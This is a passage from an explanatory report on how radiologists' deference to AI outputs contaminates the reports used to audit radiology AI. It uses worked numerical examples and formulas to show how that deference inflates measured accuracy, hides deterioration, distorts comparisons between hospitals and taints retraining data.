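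On average, the AI flagged 107 of every 1,000 scans. Radiologists would confirm 75 of those flags at the early rate and 93 at the later rate. The audits can't show whether the 18 extra confirmations were real clots, because their figures would be the same either way. If all 18 were real, the early reports had missed them and the early audit underestimated the AI's positive predictive value. If none were real, the positive predictive value is still 70%, and the later audit counts 18 false alarms as true positives.

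An audit's result also depends on who signs the reports. Female radiologists confirmed 88.4% of the AI's flags on average and male radiologists 82.0%, so the same software would score higher in a department with more women. These figures don't show which group's judgement was more accurate.

### Why radiologists rejected fewer flags

Radiologists may have grown used to the tool and checked its flags less carefully. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero over the five years. Small caseloads may explain part of that drop, because the least busy quarter of radiologists typically read only seven scans each, and someone who sees one flag can easily reject none. At the 95th percentile, the rejection rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. The researchers suggest that some radiologists deferred too much at first and later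 recovered their independence. But the percentiles do not follow the same people from year to year, so staff turnover could produce a similar curve.

The record of how radiologists used the alerts does not clearly show that they deferred to the AI. The typical radiologist had opened the scan before the alert arrived in 99.7% of cases, and so could have formed a first impression. This may not offer much protection, since readers in the Milan experiment often abandoned correct first opinions after seeing a wrong suggestion. The researchers also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's key image. Those who looked at 8% of the key images rejected 19.1% of flags, those who looked at 26% rejected 9.1%, and those who looked at 45% rejected 19.2%. If careless agreement explained the fall, the group that looked least should have rejected the fewest flags.

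Radiologists who defer to AI may also use other evidence differently. In the experiment in *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, clinical history helped radiologists most in the cases where it was most informative. When they also saw AI advice, this relationship reversed.

A more favourable explanation is that radiologists learned to trust a reliable tool. If they at first gave it too little weight, like the participants in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, they had good reason to move toward the AI. But learning requires feedback, and repeat scans provided little, because only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. Radiologists could still have learned from colleagues, treating doctors or a second look at the flagged slice.

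Evidence from elsewhere suggests that most rejections are correct. The trade outlet DOTmed reports that adjudicators in a study at Northwell, a New York health system, sided with the radiologist in 85.6% of cases where the AI had flagged a clot and the radiologist had not. If the same share applied here, only about 4 of the 30 rejections per 100 flags in the first year would have been mistakes. Learning could then justify accepting about 4 more flags per 100, but radiologists accepted 17 more. This comparison is only suggestive because the two settings may differ in their software, patients and radiologists. AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?* describes a 2023 study from the University of Alabama at Birmingham in which AI triage for pulmonary embolism did not improve radiologists' accuracy or reduce their misses. Large gains from trusting the flags would have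 shown up in that study, although the team wanted a bigger sample to assess misses.

Institutional pressure could have had the same effect as deference, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and co-authors mention liability as a possible influence. AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), an interview with Bernstein, describes research in which small workflow choices, such as whether the radiologist reviewed the images once or twice, changed how jurors saw responsibility for an error. Fear of lawsuits would explain why radiologists became more willing to accept positive flags specifically. However, the risk of lawsuits existed from the first day, so it explains a gradual fall only if radiologists became more aware of it. This explanation also fits poorly with the large differences between colleagues in the same hospital system.

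Changes in the software are harder to rule out. The vendor integrated the alerts more closely with the worklist and image viewer during the study, although the researchers describe the core functionality as consistent. They report the share of scans the AI flagged for the whole period but not for each year. If an update had stopped the tool from raising doubtful flags, radiologists would have rejected fewer flags without changing their behaviour.

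Emergency departments' share of the scans also rose, from 56% to 75%. This can't explain the fall in rejections, which was similar among emergency scans alone.

The averaging method could exaggerate the change. Each site counts equally, whether it performed 2,625 scans or 47,175, and time is measured from the first rollout in 2019 rather than from each site's own start. By the second anniversary of that rollout, three more of the sites in the average had joined the original three. If the original sites had kept rejecting 30% of flags and the new ones had rejected none, the average would have fallen only to 15%, so the new sites could explain part of the fall but not all of it.

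### The share of positive reports barely changed

Radiologists reported a clot in 10.11% of scans before the tool was introduced and 10.25% afterward, a difference well within sampling error. This is hard to explain if radiologists simply accepted more of the AI's flags. If the AI kept flagging the same share of scans, accepting 87 flags per 100 instead of 70 would have raised the share of positive reports by about 1.8 percentage points between the first year and the second. The researchers saw no change in the monthly rate, but it varied between 7% and 14%, which could hide a modest rise.

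The tool may have flagged fewer scans, for example after a software update, or fewer of the later patients may have had clots. Or radiologists may have moved toward the AI in both directions, accepting more of its positive results and reporting fewer clots that it had not found. Because the AI classified nearly 90% of scans as negative, a small change in how often radiologists disagreed with those results would have a large effect on the share of positive reports. If disagreement fell from 3% to 2%, which is within the range the researchers describe, that share would drop by about 0.9 percentage points, canceling half of the expected rise. An auditor would see a stable number of diagnoses and better agreement with the AI, even if radiologists were copying more of its false alarms and misses.

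When the researchers averaged across radiologists instead of scans, the rate of positive reports rose from 10.45% to 12.05%. That average gives a radiologist who read a handful of scans as much weight as one who read a thousand, so it is a poor measure of the number of diagnoses.

Death rates do not resolve the question either. The abstract reports no change in mortality, but the full results show that the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.34% to 5.13%, while the share who died within a year hardly changed. The later period included the Covid-19 pandemic and a larger share of emergency scans, so the rise is not evidence that the AI did harm.

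### What the follow-up scans add

Second scans give only limited evidence of who was right when the AI and the radiologist disagreed, because few of these patients had one. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. The published percentages and test statistics imply that in only 26 of these 1,375 patients had the AI flagged a clot on the first scan that the radiologist rejected. On the second scan, the AI and the radiologist agreed that there was a clot in 8 of the 26 (31%, 95% confidence interval about 17% to 50%) and that there was none in 17.

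In another 48 patients, only the radiologist had reported a clot on the first scan. The second time, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot in 26 of them, both found one in 7, and only the radiologist reported one in the other 15.

A larger group would help only a little, because a second scan is an unreliable check on the first report. Doctors treat a reported clot with blood thinners, so it may be gone by the second scan, and a new clot may form in a patient who had none. Even when the AI and the radiologist had both reported a clot on the first scan, both reported one again in only 36.1% of patients. Patients who return for another scan also differ from those who don't, probably because many still have symptoms. The radiologist who reports the second scan can again see the AI's result, so that report is a contaminated reference too.

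### Data that would separate learning from deference

The most useful evidence would be an independent diagnosis for a sample of flagged scans from each year. Radiologists who had learned to use the tool well would accept more of its correct flags while still rejecting the wrong ones, whereas those who had become more deferential would accept more of both. Agreement rates alone cannot distinguish these patterns because they would rise in either case.

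Hospitals could also hide the AI's results for some periods. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is possible in daily work. Eleven radiologists read 18,680 chest X-rays over four months, with the AI's results visible for two months and hidden for the other two. When the AI had found no abnormality, the radiologists took 10.8 seconds per X-ray with its results visible and 13.1 seconds with them hidden. When it had found an abnormality, their reading times did not differ significantly.

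The same design could compare what radiologists report when the tool's results are visible and when they are hidden. If using the tool had taught radiologists to recognise clots they used to miss, they would still report more clots than before when the results were hidden. If the improvement in agreement disappeared in those periods, the visible results must have been causing it. An independent diagnosis would still be needed to show whether radiologists were right to rely on the results.

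The staggered rollout offers an easier way to test why rejections fell. If a software update caused the fall, rejection rates should have dropped at every site around the same date. If radiologists needed time to get used to the tool, rates should have started high at each new site and then fallen, though radiologists who already used it elsewhere would make this pattern less clear. Following the same radiologists from their first flag would remove the effect of staff turnover. The researchers plan to use the rollout and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists to estimate the AI's causal effects.

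### When AI writes the first draft

AI influences a report most directly when it writes the first draft, because a radiologist can ignore a flag but has to edit a draft to keep the AI's words out of the report. Omissions in the draft are especially easy to miss because there is no incorrect sentence to notice.

There is very little direct evidence on how often draft errors reach the signed report. Huang, Zhu and Ni reviewed 101 studies of AI report generation in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026) and judged none to have a low risk of bias. The studies reported omissions and false findings so inconsistently that the reviewers could not pool the results.

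An obvious test is to plant errors in AI drafts and count how many remain in the signed reports. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) planted such errors in a small pilot, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*. Three readers reported 20 chest CTs, starting from a simulated AI draft for half of them and a standard template for the rest. Half of the drafts contained one to three planted errors. The signed reports contained an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors when readers began with a draft and 0.38 when they began with a template, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 30 reports in the draft group therefore contained about eight such errors, but Acosta and colleagues do not say how many of those were planted. Their software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, which would help readers catch a false finding but not an omission. Four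 of the seven authors worked part-time for a company that develops radiology AI.

The check of generated impressions that Kottler described comes closest to measuring what share of draft errors remain after radiologists edit them. The error rate fell from 4.8% before editing to 1.0% after, so if all the remaining errors came from the drafts, about one in five draft errors remained. This figure may not apply to drafts that an AI writes from images, because radiologists who have dictated the findings themselves already know what the impression should contain.

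Studies in clinical settings have mostly measured speed and overall quality. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026), Bai, Zhang and colleagues had two junior radiologists report each of 296 patients' chest X-rays, one by editing an AI draft and the other from scratch. Editing took 18.3% less time, and experts scored the edited reports slightly higher for quality, 4.36 against 4.12. Comparing each pair of reports finding by finding could show which of the AI's errors appeared only in the edited one, but the published comparison uses overall scores. A senior radiologist reviewed both reports before issuing the final one, so the final report was not independent of the AI either.

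In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), Sridharan, Png and colleagues had eight radiologists in Singapore report 1,054 chest X-rays without AI and then, at least four weeks later, with it. In the second round, software turned each AI finding into a tag that the radiologist could accept or reject, and built the report from the accepted tags. Radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% of cases, but in only 3.1% did they add one that the AI had missed. The researchers consider this indirect evidence that radiologists remained vigilant. The removals show that radiologists rejected many suggestions, but the low rate of additions could mean either that the AI missed little or that the radiologists missed the same things.

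Their reading times give some reason to worry about the second possibility. On X-rays that the AI classed as normal, the median time to produce a report fell from two minutes to 12 seconds. Much of the saving may come from not having to dictate, and the radiologists had also read the same images before. Comparing the first-round and second-round reports could have shown whether findings disappeared, but Sridharan and colleagues did not publish that comparison or assess accuracy.

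The largest of these studies, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), took place at Northwestern Medicine in Illinois. It compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists had started from AI drafts with the same number from before the drafts were available. Reporting was 15.5% faster with drafts. In a sample of 800 reports, reviewers who did not know which ones had used drafts found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later corrected or added to 17 of the reports that had used drafts and 16 of the earlier ones, but such addenda reveal only errors that someone notices.

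Reports can be equally accurate with and without AI drafts even if radiologists leave some of the drafts' errors in, because the drafts may prevent as many mistakes as they introduce. Drafts can even improve reports. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, cites a study in which AI drafts raised radiologists' sensitivity for a widened mediastinum, the central part of the chest, from 84.3% to 90.8%. The study's corresponding author worked for the developer. Even a more accurate report is a poor check on the AI if the remaining errors came from the AI.

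The Northwestern study also shows how this can affect an audit. The researchers used the text of the model's drafts to flag urgent cases of pneumothorax in shadow mode, with the alerts hidden from radiologists. The final reports confirmed 56 of the 78 alerts. But some radiologists at the hospitals could already use the same model's drafts when writing those reports. Only a limited group had access, so this probably had little effect on the count of 56. If every radiologist had started from a draft, the reports would not have been independent of the AI, even with the alerts hidden.

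## How copied errors inflate accuracy and hide deterioration

Textbooks on diagnostic testing named this problem long before hospitals bought AI. Diagnostic review bias occurs when the person interpreting the reference standard already knows the result of the test under evaluation. Incorporation bias occurs when that result is itself part of the reference standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) illustrates both with earlier research. One study compared Doppler ultrasound with venography, an X-ray examination of the veins, and gave no indication that the people reading the venograms were unaware of the ultrasound results. Another tested how well X-rays and CT detect a faulty shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. Its reference was the surgeons' decision to operate, made after they had seen the same images.

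An audit of radiology AI can have diagnostic review bias if the radiologist has seen the AI's flag, and incorporation bias if the report began as an AI draft. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, treat the two as one fault because both raise sensitivity and specificity. According to the Catalog of Bias, a reference site on research errors, incorporation bias can also lower them. Diagnostic review bias could do the same if radiologists reacted against the test. Kohn and co-authors add that a study using the treating doctor's final diagnosis as its reference answers a different question, namely how well the test predicts what the doctor will diagnose.

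Researchers who review accuracy studies look for such faults with a tool called QUADAS. Its second version has a section on the reference standard, where reviewers consider whether the people who interpreted it knew the test result. Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues published the third version, QUADAS-3, in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers using it first define the ideal accuracy trial for their question, then judge each accuracy estimate for bias in four domains: participants, index test, target condition and analysis. A reference influenced by the AI fits best under "target condition", because the influence affects how the study decides who has the disease. Judging each estimate separately suits AI audits, because a hospital may have one sensitivity figure from shadow mode and another from live use, and only the live figure is based on reports by radiologists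 who could see the AI's output.

Contaminated references have appeared in published research on radiology AI. Agarwal, Wood and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging*, reviewed 16 studies of software that finds abnormalities on brain scans. In one, the AI's output had informed the reference standard, so the reviewers left it out of their pooled estimate. Five others used the clinical report alone as the reference, which the reviewers rated as a high risk of bias because a single radiologist can be wrong. In two of those five, both included in the pooled estimate, the AI had sorted the worklist before radiologists read the scans, so it may also have influenced their reports.

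### An example with 10,000 scans

Suppose a hospital runs an AI tool on 10,000 scans, of which 1,000 show a disease. The tool correctly flags 800 of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 450 of the other 9,000. Its true sensitivity is therefore 80%, its true specificity 95% and its true positive predictive value 64%.

To isolate the effect of copying, suppose also that the radiologists would read every scan correctly without the AI. With the AI's output in view, they leave out half of the 200 findings it missed and accept a fifth of its 450 false alarms. That gives 100 omission errors and 90 commission errors. An auditor who compares the AI with the reports would then draw up this table:

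| | Report: disease | Report: no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI flags it** | 890 | 360 | 1,250 |
| **AI does not flag it** | 100 | 8,650 | 8,750 |
| **Total** | 990 | 9,010 | 10,000 |

The 100 omission errors are shared misses, real findings that are absent from both the AI output and the report. The auditor counts them as true negatives, in the bottom right cell with 8,550 healthy patients. Each one improves the AI's figures twice, by removing a false negative and adding a true negative. The 90 accepted false alarms move from the top right cell to the top left, where they count as true positives.

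| Measure | True value | Value in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.0% | 89.9% |
| Specificity | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| Negative predictive value | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| AI errors | 650 | 460 |

The errors are hard to detect from the number of positive reports, because the omissions and the accepted false alarms nearly cancel out. Radiologists report the disease in 990 patients when 1,000 have it, but 90 of those 990 are healthy, and radiologists report 100 patients with the disease as not having it.

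Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the shared misses. If the radiologists rejected every false alarm, apparent sensitivity would still be 88.9%, while the positive predictive value would stay at its true 64%. This matters because the experiments on false alarms conflict and give no firm basis for assuming that radiologists accept a fifth of these alarms.

The effect of accepted false alarms on the positive predictive value (PPV) follows a simple rule. If radiologists confirm all the correct flags and accept a share *f* of the false ones, then:

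apparent PPV = PPV + *f* × (1 − PPV)

Copied errors can inflate the positive predictive value more when its true value is low. If only 100 of the 10,000 patients had the disease, the same tool would produce 80 correct flags and 495 false alarms, a positive predictive value of 13.9%. If radiologists accepted a fifth of the false alarms, the apparent value would more than double, to 31.1%. They would report the disease in 189 patients, 99 of whom would be healthy. Radiologists may accept a smaller share, though, when a tool's flags are usually wrong.

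### A formula for apparent sensitivity

When radiologists accept no false alarms, the inflation of sensitivity depends on only two quantities. Call the AI's true sensitivity *Se* and the deference rate for AI misses *q*. Of the patients who have the disease, the AI finds a share *Se*, and the radiologists report all of these. The AI misses the remaining 1 − *Se*. The radiologists would have found all of them alone, but they now report only a share 1 − *q*. The auditor therefore counts *Se* + (1 − *Se*)(1 − *q*) as diseased, and the AI has flagged *Se* of that total:

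apparent sensitivity = *Se* / (*Se* + (1 − *Se*)(1 − *q*))

In the example, this is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 88.9%. If *q* is 0, the audit gives the true sensitivity. If *q* is 1, the audit gives 100% for any tool that finds at least one case, however many it misses.

The formula is easier to interpret as odds. A tool with a sensitivity of 80% finds four cases for every one it misses. When radiologists defer to the tool, the auditor doesn't see a share *q* of its misses, so the apparent odds are the true odds divided by 1 − *q*. If *q* is one half, the apparent odds double from 4 to 8, which corresponds to an apparent sensitivity of 88.9%.

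Experiments give a rough idea of a realistic value for *q*. The fall from 71% to 39% in the study by Taib and colleagues implies a *q* of about 0.45, which would make a true sensitivity of 80% appear as 87.9%. The range of a third to a half found across the experiments on AI misses would make it appear as 85.7% to 88.9%. Deference in daily practice could be higher or lower.

### When radiologists also make their own mistakes

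Radiologists also make mistakes when they read without the AI, although assuming otherwise simplifies the arithmetic. Suppose that without the AI they have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

If the radiologists cannot see the AI's output, they report 720 of the 800 cases it found and 180 of the 200 it missed. They also report the disease in 90 healthy patients, of whom the AI flagged only four or five. Measured against these reports, the AI's sensitivity is 73.2%, almost seven points below its true value of 80%. The figure drops because about 86 healthy patients with a positive report and no flag count as cases that the AI missed. The radiologists' own misses don't lower it, since the AI found 720 of the 900 cases they correctly reported, which is still 80%.

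If the radiologists in this example see the AI's output, they leave out half of the findings they would otherwise have reported on scans the AI didn't flag, and they accept a fifth of the flags they would otherwise have dismissed. They do this whether the AI is right or wrong, so seeing its output also corrects some of their mistakes.

| Number of scans (rounded) | AI output hidden | AI output visible |
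|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 725 | 830 |
| AI only | 525 | 420 |
| Report only | 265 | 133 |
| Both negative | 8,485 | 8,617 |
| **Apparent AI sensitivity** | **73.2%** | **86.2%** |

The AI's true sensitivity is 80% in both columns. The radiologists' independent errors lower the audit's figure, and deference raises it. A hospital that followed the Royal College's protocol, with one audit in shadow mode and another in live use, could see measured sensitivity rise by 13 points even though the tool had not changed. Meanwhile, the reports would have become worse, because with these deference rates radiologists report 826 of the 1,000 real cases when they can see the AI's output, compared with 900 when they can't.

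The biases cancel somewhere between the two columns. If radiologists dropped about 27% of their findings on unflagged scans and accepted about 11% of the flags they would otherwise have dismissed, the audit would give the correct sensitivity of 80%, but only by accident. If either rate changed, the figure would be wrong.

Kohn and colleagues point out that a test that performs poorly despite a bias in its favour must really be poor. They apply this to a study of X-rays for faulty shunts, in which sensitivity was inadequate even though incorporation bias could only have raised it. This reasoning is useful for reading flawed studies, but an auditor of radiology AI can't automatically treat a report-based figure as an upper limit, since the radiologists' own false positives may have lowered it.

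Assuming that the two sets of errors are unrelated also makes the audit seem more reliable than it is. Faint findings are hard for everyone to see, so the AI and the radiologist will sometimes miss the same one even when neither influences the other. Kohn and colleagues give an example from whooping cough. Of 27 patients who had the infection, a genetic test detected 10, a sensitivity of 37%. The usual reference, a bacterial culture, detected only 8, and the genetic test was positive in 5 of those 8. Measured against the culture, its sensitivity was 62.5%. The laboratory had not seen the other test's results, but infections that one test missed were more likely to be missed by the other.

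Taib's figures give a rough estimate of each effect. Suppose radiologists report everything the AI finds and make no false-positive reports. If they found 71% of the AI's misses unaided, a tool with a true sensitivity of 80% would score 84.9% with its output hidden. If they found 39% with the output visible, it would score 91.1%. About five points of the inflation would come from findings that are hard for both the AI and radiologists, and about six from radiologists deferring to the AI, which is the only part that hiding its output removes.

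### Why trends can mislead

Even if the absolute figures are wrong, an audit might still show whether the tool is getting worse. The Royal College takes roughly this view in its guidance, which says that full adjudication may be unnecessary for detecting drift, "provided the same method is applied consistently". The table below tests that advice, using the formula for radiologists who make no mistakes of their own.

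| True sensitivity | Apparent, *q* = 0 | Apparent, *q* = 0.3 | Apparent, *q* = 0.6 | Apparent, *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.0% | 92.8% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 85.1% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| 70% | 70.0% | 76.9% | 85.4% | 92.1% |
| 60% | 60.0% | 68.2% | 78.9% | 88.2% |

If the deference rate stays constant, the audit's sensitivity estimate moves in the same direction as true sensitivity but understates the change. With *q* at 0.8, a fall in true sensitivity from 80% to 60% appears as a fall from 95.2% to 88.2%, or seven points instead of 20. The audit understates the change most for highly sensitive tools. At the same deference rate, a fall from 95% to 90% appears as a fall from 99.0% to 97.8%.

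Such small changes are hard to distinguish from chance. In a department that sees 50 real cases a month, an AI with a sensitivity of 80% misses ten, but with *q* at 0.8 only two appear in the audit as disagreements. If sensitivity falls to 60%, the AI misses twenty and four appear in the audit. If monthly counts vary randomly around an average of two (a Poisson distribution), about one month in seven will have four or more even when nothing has changed. With no deference, the audit would show all twenty misses against an average of ten, and a count of twenty or more would occur by chance in only about one month in 300.

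The advice fails more seriously if the deference rate changes. Suppose the AI's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% while *q* rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The apparent sensitivity goes from 85.1% to 85.4%, so the tool seems stable or very slightly better even though the auditor used the same method both times. The AI used to find 4 cases for every one it missed and now finds 2.33, a drop of about 42%. The share of its misses that radiologists still report has fallen from 0.7 to 0.4, or about 43%, so the two changes nearly cancel.

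The College also suggests tracking how often the AI and the radiologist disagree, and says that a rise from 3% to 8% over two audit cycles, for example, could prompt a targeted review. This would not help in the example of 10,000 scans. With 450 false alarms that the radiologists always reject, disagreements would fall from 590 to 570, or from 5.9% of scans to 5.7%, while the number of patients whose disease neither the AI nor the report mentions would triple, from 60 to 180.

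In practice, the deference rate may well change over time. The falling rejection rate for pulmonary embolism flags shows that agreement between radiologists and a tool can shift a great deal within two years, but not how much of that shift was deference. Those were positive flags, whereas *q* concerns misses, for which disagreement showed no comparable fall. The deference rate could also fall, because radiologists who notice that a tool has become unreliable may check it more carefully, which would make the deterioration easier to see. The danger is that the tool declines too gradually for anyone to notice while they work.

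A falling deference rate can make the tool appear to get worse when it hasn't. Suppose a hospital trains its radiologists to question the AI, and *q* drops from 0.6 to 0.3. If true sensitivity stayed at 80%, the sensitivity measured by the audit would fall from 90.9% to 85.1% because the radiologists were catching more of the AI's mistakes. Managers could wrongly conclude that the software was failing.

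Statisticians have studied a related problem in software that predicts which patients will become ill. Doctors treat the patients whom the software rates as high risk, and the treatment changes their outcomes. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) explains that accuracy figures are biased unless the analyst adjusts for the likelihood of treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated doctors who ignored the software, doctors who treated patients in proportion to their predicted risk, and doctors who treated nearly everyone above a predicted risk of 50% and almost nobody below it. In one scenario, greater trust in the software substantially delayed the detection of a decline. In another, it made little difference and may even have sped up detection, because more of the patients whose risk had changed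 most stayed in the monitored group.

The parallel is imperfect because treatment changes the patient's outcome, while a radiologist who copies a miss changes only the record of what the scan shows. Still, the mixed result is a reason not to assume that radiologists' deference always hides a tool's decline to the same degree. The degree depends on which cases the tool starts to get wrong and whether radiologists defer to it in those cases.

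A constant method still has some use, because an auditor who applies one will probably notice a sudden surge in false alarms, provided radiologists reject most of them. But the College's condition covers only the auditor's procedure. Its advice works only if the radiologists' deference and their own error rates also stay the same between audits, and a department cannot check either from the AI outputs and reports alone.

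### Comparing hospitals

Differences between hospitals create the same problem as changes over time. Suppose two hospitals use the same tool on similar patients, and its true sensitivity is 80% at both. Radiologists defer to 20% of its misses at the first hospital and 60% at the second. The audits would show sensitivities of 83.3% and 90.9%. The second hospital would look better, although the tool and radiologists would both miss 120 of every 1,000 patients with the disease there, compared with 40 at the first. Even if the tool's true sensitivity at the second hospital were 75%, the audit there would show 88.2%, still higher than at the first.

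Assess-AI, the American College of Radiology (ACR) registry, makes such comparisons routine and, according to the *Assess AI Report User Guide*, updates them every month. The ACR says hospitals can use the service to manage performance, product selection and risk. A low score might lead a hospital to replace a tool or investigate its scanners. But a hospital can also score low because its radiologists are unusually good at catching the AI's mistakes, and a hospital with a high score has little reason to investigate.

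Comparisons between sites can mislead even if the radiologists are equally skilled and never see the AI's output. Lu, Platt and Dendukuri (2025), in *Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated 10,000 accuracy studies of 500 patients each, with disease prevalence ranging from 10% to 90%. When the reference standard was perfect, the test's estimated accuracy was unrelated to how common the disease appeared to be. When the reference had 95% specificity and missed some cases, estimated sensitivity was higher in studies where the disease was more common (a correlation of about 0.86), and estimated specificity was lower (correlations between −0.94 and −0.98).

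When the AI's output is hidden from the radiologists with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, its apparent sensitivity is 73.2% if 10% of patients have the disease, but 53.6% if only 2% do. It falls because false positives make up a much larger share of the radiologists' positive reports when the disease is rarer. A hospital with 2% prevalence could raise the figure by 26 points, to 79.4%, by showing radiologists the output, if they defer to it as before. That is close to the AI's true sensitivity, but only because the reports now follow the AI's output. Ranking sites by apparent sensitivity therefore reflects differences in their patients, their radiologists' skill and their radiologists' willingness to overrule the software, as well as the quality of the tool.

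### Training new models on contaminated reports

Developers also use reports as training data, so copied errors can pass from one version of a tool to the next. In the example with imperfect radiologists, reports written without the AI include 180 of the 200 findings that it missed, while reports written with the AI include only 90. A developer who trained the next version on the second set would label 110 of the 200 findings as normal, even though these are the findings on which the tool most needs correction.

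A new model could amplify the error. If it could not distinguish the 90 reported findings from the 110 unreported ones, and gave each kind of finding its most common label, it would label all 200 normal. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) examines this kind of amplification in models whose past outputs influence their future training data. In its experiments and theory, retraining could make a model both more useful and more biased. The bias stayed within limits when the model was consistently calibrated, meaning roughly that its outputs reproduced the frequencies in its training data.

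Retraining on reports does not necessarily make a tool worse overall. When the radiologists in the first example made no mistakes of their own, their reports contained 900 of the 1,000 real findings, more than the 800 that the AI had found. A model trained on those reports could improve, but it would improve less than one trained on independent readings, and its remaining mistakes would be concentrated where the reports were wrong. The next audit would then look too favourable even if radiologists could not see the new version's output, because the model would have learned the same omissions found in earlier reports.

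A small experiment illustrates how shared errors of this kind distort an evaluation. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis on 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI model. The model had learned from labels in the same public collection as the X-rays. Measured against those labels, the AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing the labels or the AI's predictions. Measured against their grades, the students' accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% with the AI, a gain that was not statistically significant.

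Of the 25 X-rays labelled normal, the panel reclassified five as showing arthritis. It reclassified none of the 25 labelled abnormal as normal. When the AI and the original label had missed the same arthritis, a student who agreed with the AI scored a point and a student who spotted the disease lost one. The study cannot show how large this effect would be in a hospital, because the students had no medical training, the panel members often disagreed, and the second comparison left out 23 X-rays that the panel judged indeterminate. The panel also graded more severely on average, so some of its corrections may reflect a stricter standard.

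Repeated retraining could make the problem worse. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed risk scores updated with data from patients whose care the previous score had influenced. If a high score prompts treatment and the treatment works, the new model learns to rate such patients as low risk. The researchers found that repeated updates of this kind may worsen performance even when the fitting method improves. The mechanism in radiology is different, because a report doesn't remove the disease, but in both cases the old model has influenced data that developers treat as facts about patients.

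Fully automated reporting would be a more extreme case. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes models trained on medical text and images that earlier models had produced, with no mandatory human check. The models converged on generic descriptions while remaining falsely confident, and physicians who did not know the documents' origin judged them clinically useless after two generations. Producing more synthetic data did not prevent this, but mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved much more of the variety. Radiologists who edit drafts provide the human check missing from this experiment, so the decline should be much slower where they correct most errors, though the benefit should be smaller for omissions.

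### Monitoring without reports or diagnoses

Departments can avoid the contaminated reference by monitoring the AI without a reference. Software can compare this month's images with those from a period when the tool worked well, or check whether the tool is flagging an unusual share of scans. The Royal College recommends the flag rate as one indicator to watch between full audits. Few departments seem to do much more than that. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States and found that most monitoring was manual comparison of AI results with reports, while statistical methods were much less common.

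Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022), in *CHEXSTRAY*, built an early system of this kind for chest X-rays. It uses three types of information:

- the data stored with each image, such as the patient's age and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam
- a compressed numerical description of the image's appearance, which a neural network produces
- the probabilities that the diagnostic AI assigns to each condition

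The system uses statistical tests to measure how far recent examinations differ from a reference set, then combines the results into a single score. In experiments with simulated changes to the stream of X-rays, the score tracked the AI's measured performance.

These measurements don't use radiologists' reports, so radiologists' deference to the AI cannot distort them. They are well suited to detecting abrupt technical changes. The mammography upgrade described in the Royal College's guidance tripled the AI's recall rate, and a simple count of flags would have revealed the increase. A change in patients' ages or a new scanner should also show up, often before there are enough confirmed diagnoses to calculate accuracy.

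But a change in the images doesn't show whether the AI has become less accurate. A new scanner may alter every image slightly without affecting the diagnoses, and a system that monitors dozens of features will raise some alarms about harmless changes. A worse problem is that accuracy can fall while the totals look normal. If the sensitivity of the tool in the 10,000-scan example falls from 80% to 70% and its false alarms rise from 450 to 550, it still flags 1,250 scans. Even if the false alarms stayed at 450, the flag rate would fall only from 12.5% to 11.5%, and the same fall would occur if the tool were unchanged and about 867 patients had the disease instead of 1,000. The distribution of scores might differ between these cases, but only confirmed diagnoses would show which explanation was right.

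Soin and co-authors distinguish two kinds of drift. In covariate shift, the inputs change, such as when a hospital buys new equipment. In concept shift, the relationship between the image and the correct answer changes. Their example is a model that predicts Covid-19 deaths using chest X-rays from the height of the pandemic. Once treatment improves, similar X-rays no longer imply the same risk. Their system assumes that the relationship between image and answer stays fixed, so they did not test it on concept shift.

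Another proposal, which Chow and colleagues attribute to Venugopal and others, is to run two similar models alongside the deployed one and look for cases where their predictions differ. This could reveal a fault confined to one product. It would be less useful for findings that all three models miss, and models trained on similar reports are likely to miss some of the same findings.

Monitoring inputs and outputs also does not measure how radiologists use the tool. If *q* rises from 0.3 to 0.6 while the AI and the patients stay the same, the images, scores and flag rate will look normal. In the 10,000-scan example, the number of shared misses would double from 60 to 120.

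## Why reviewing disagreements and statistical correction fall short

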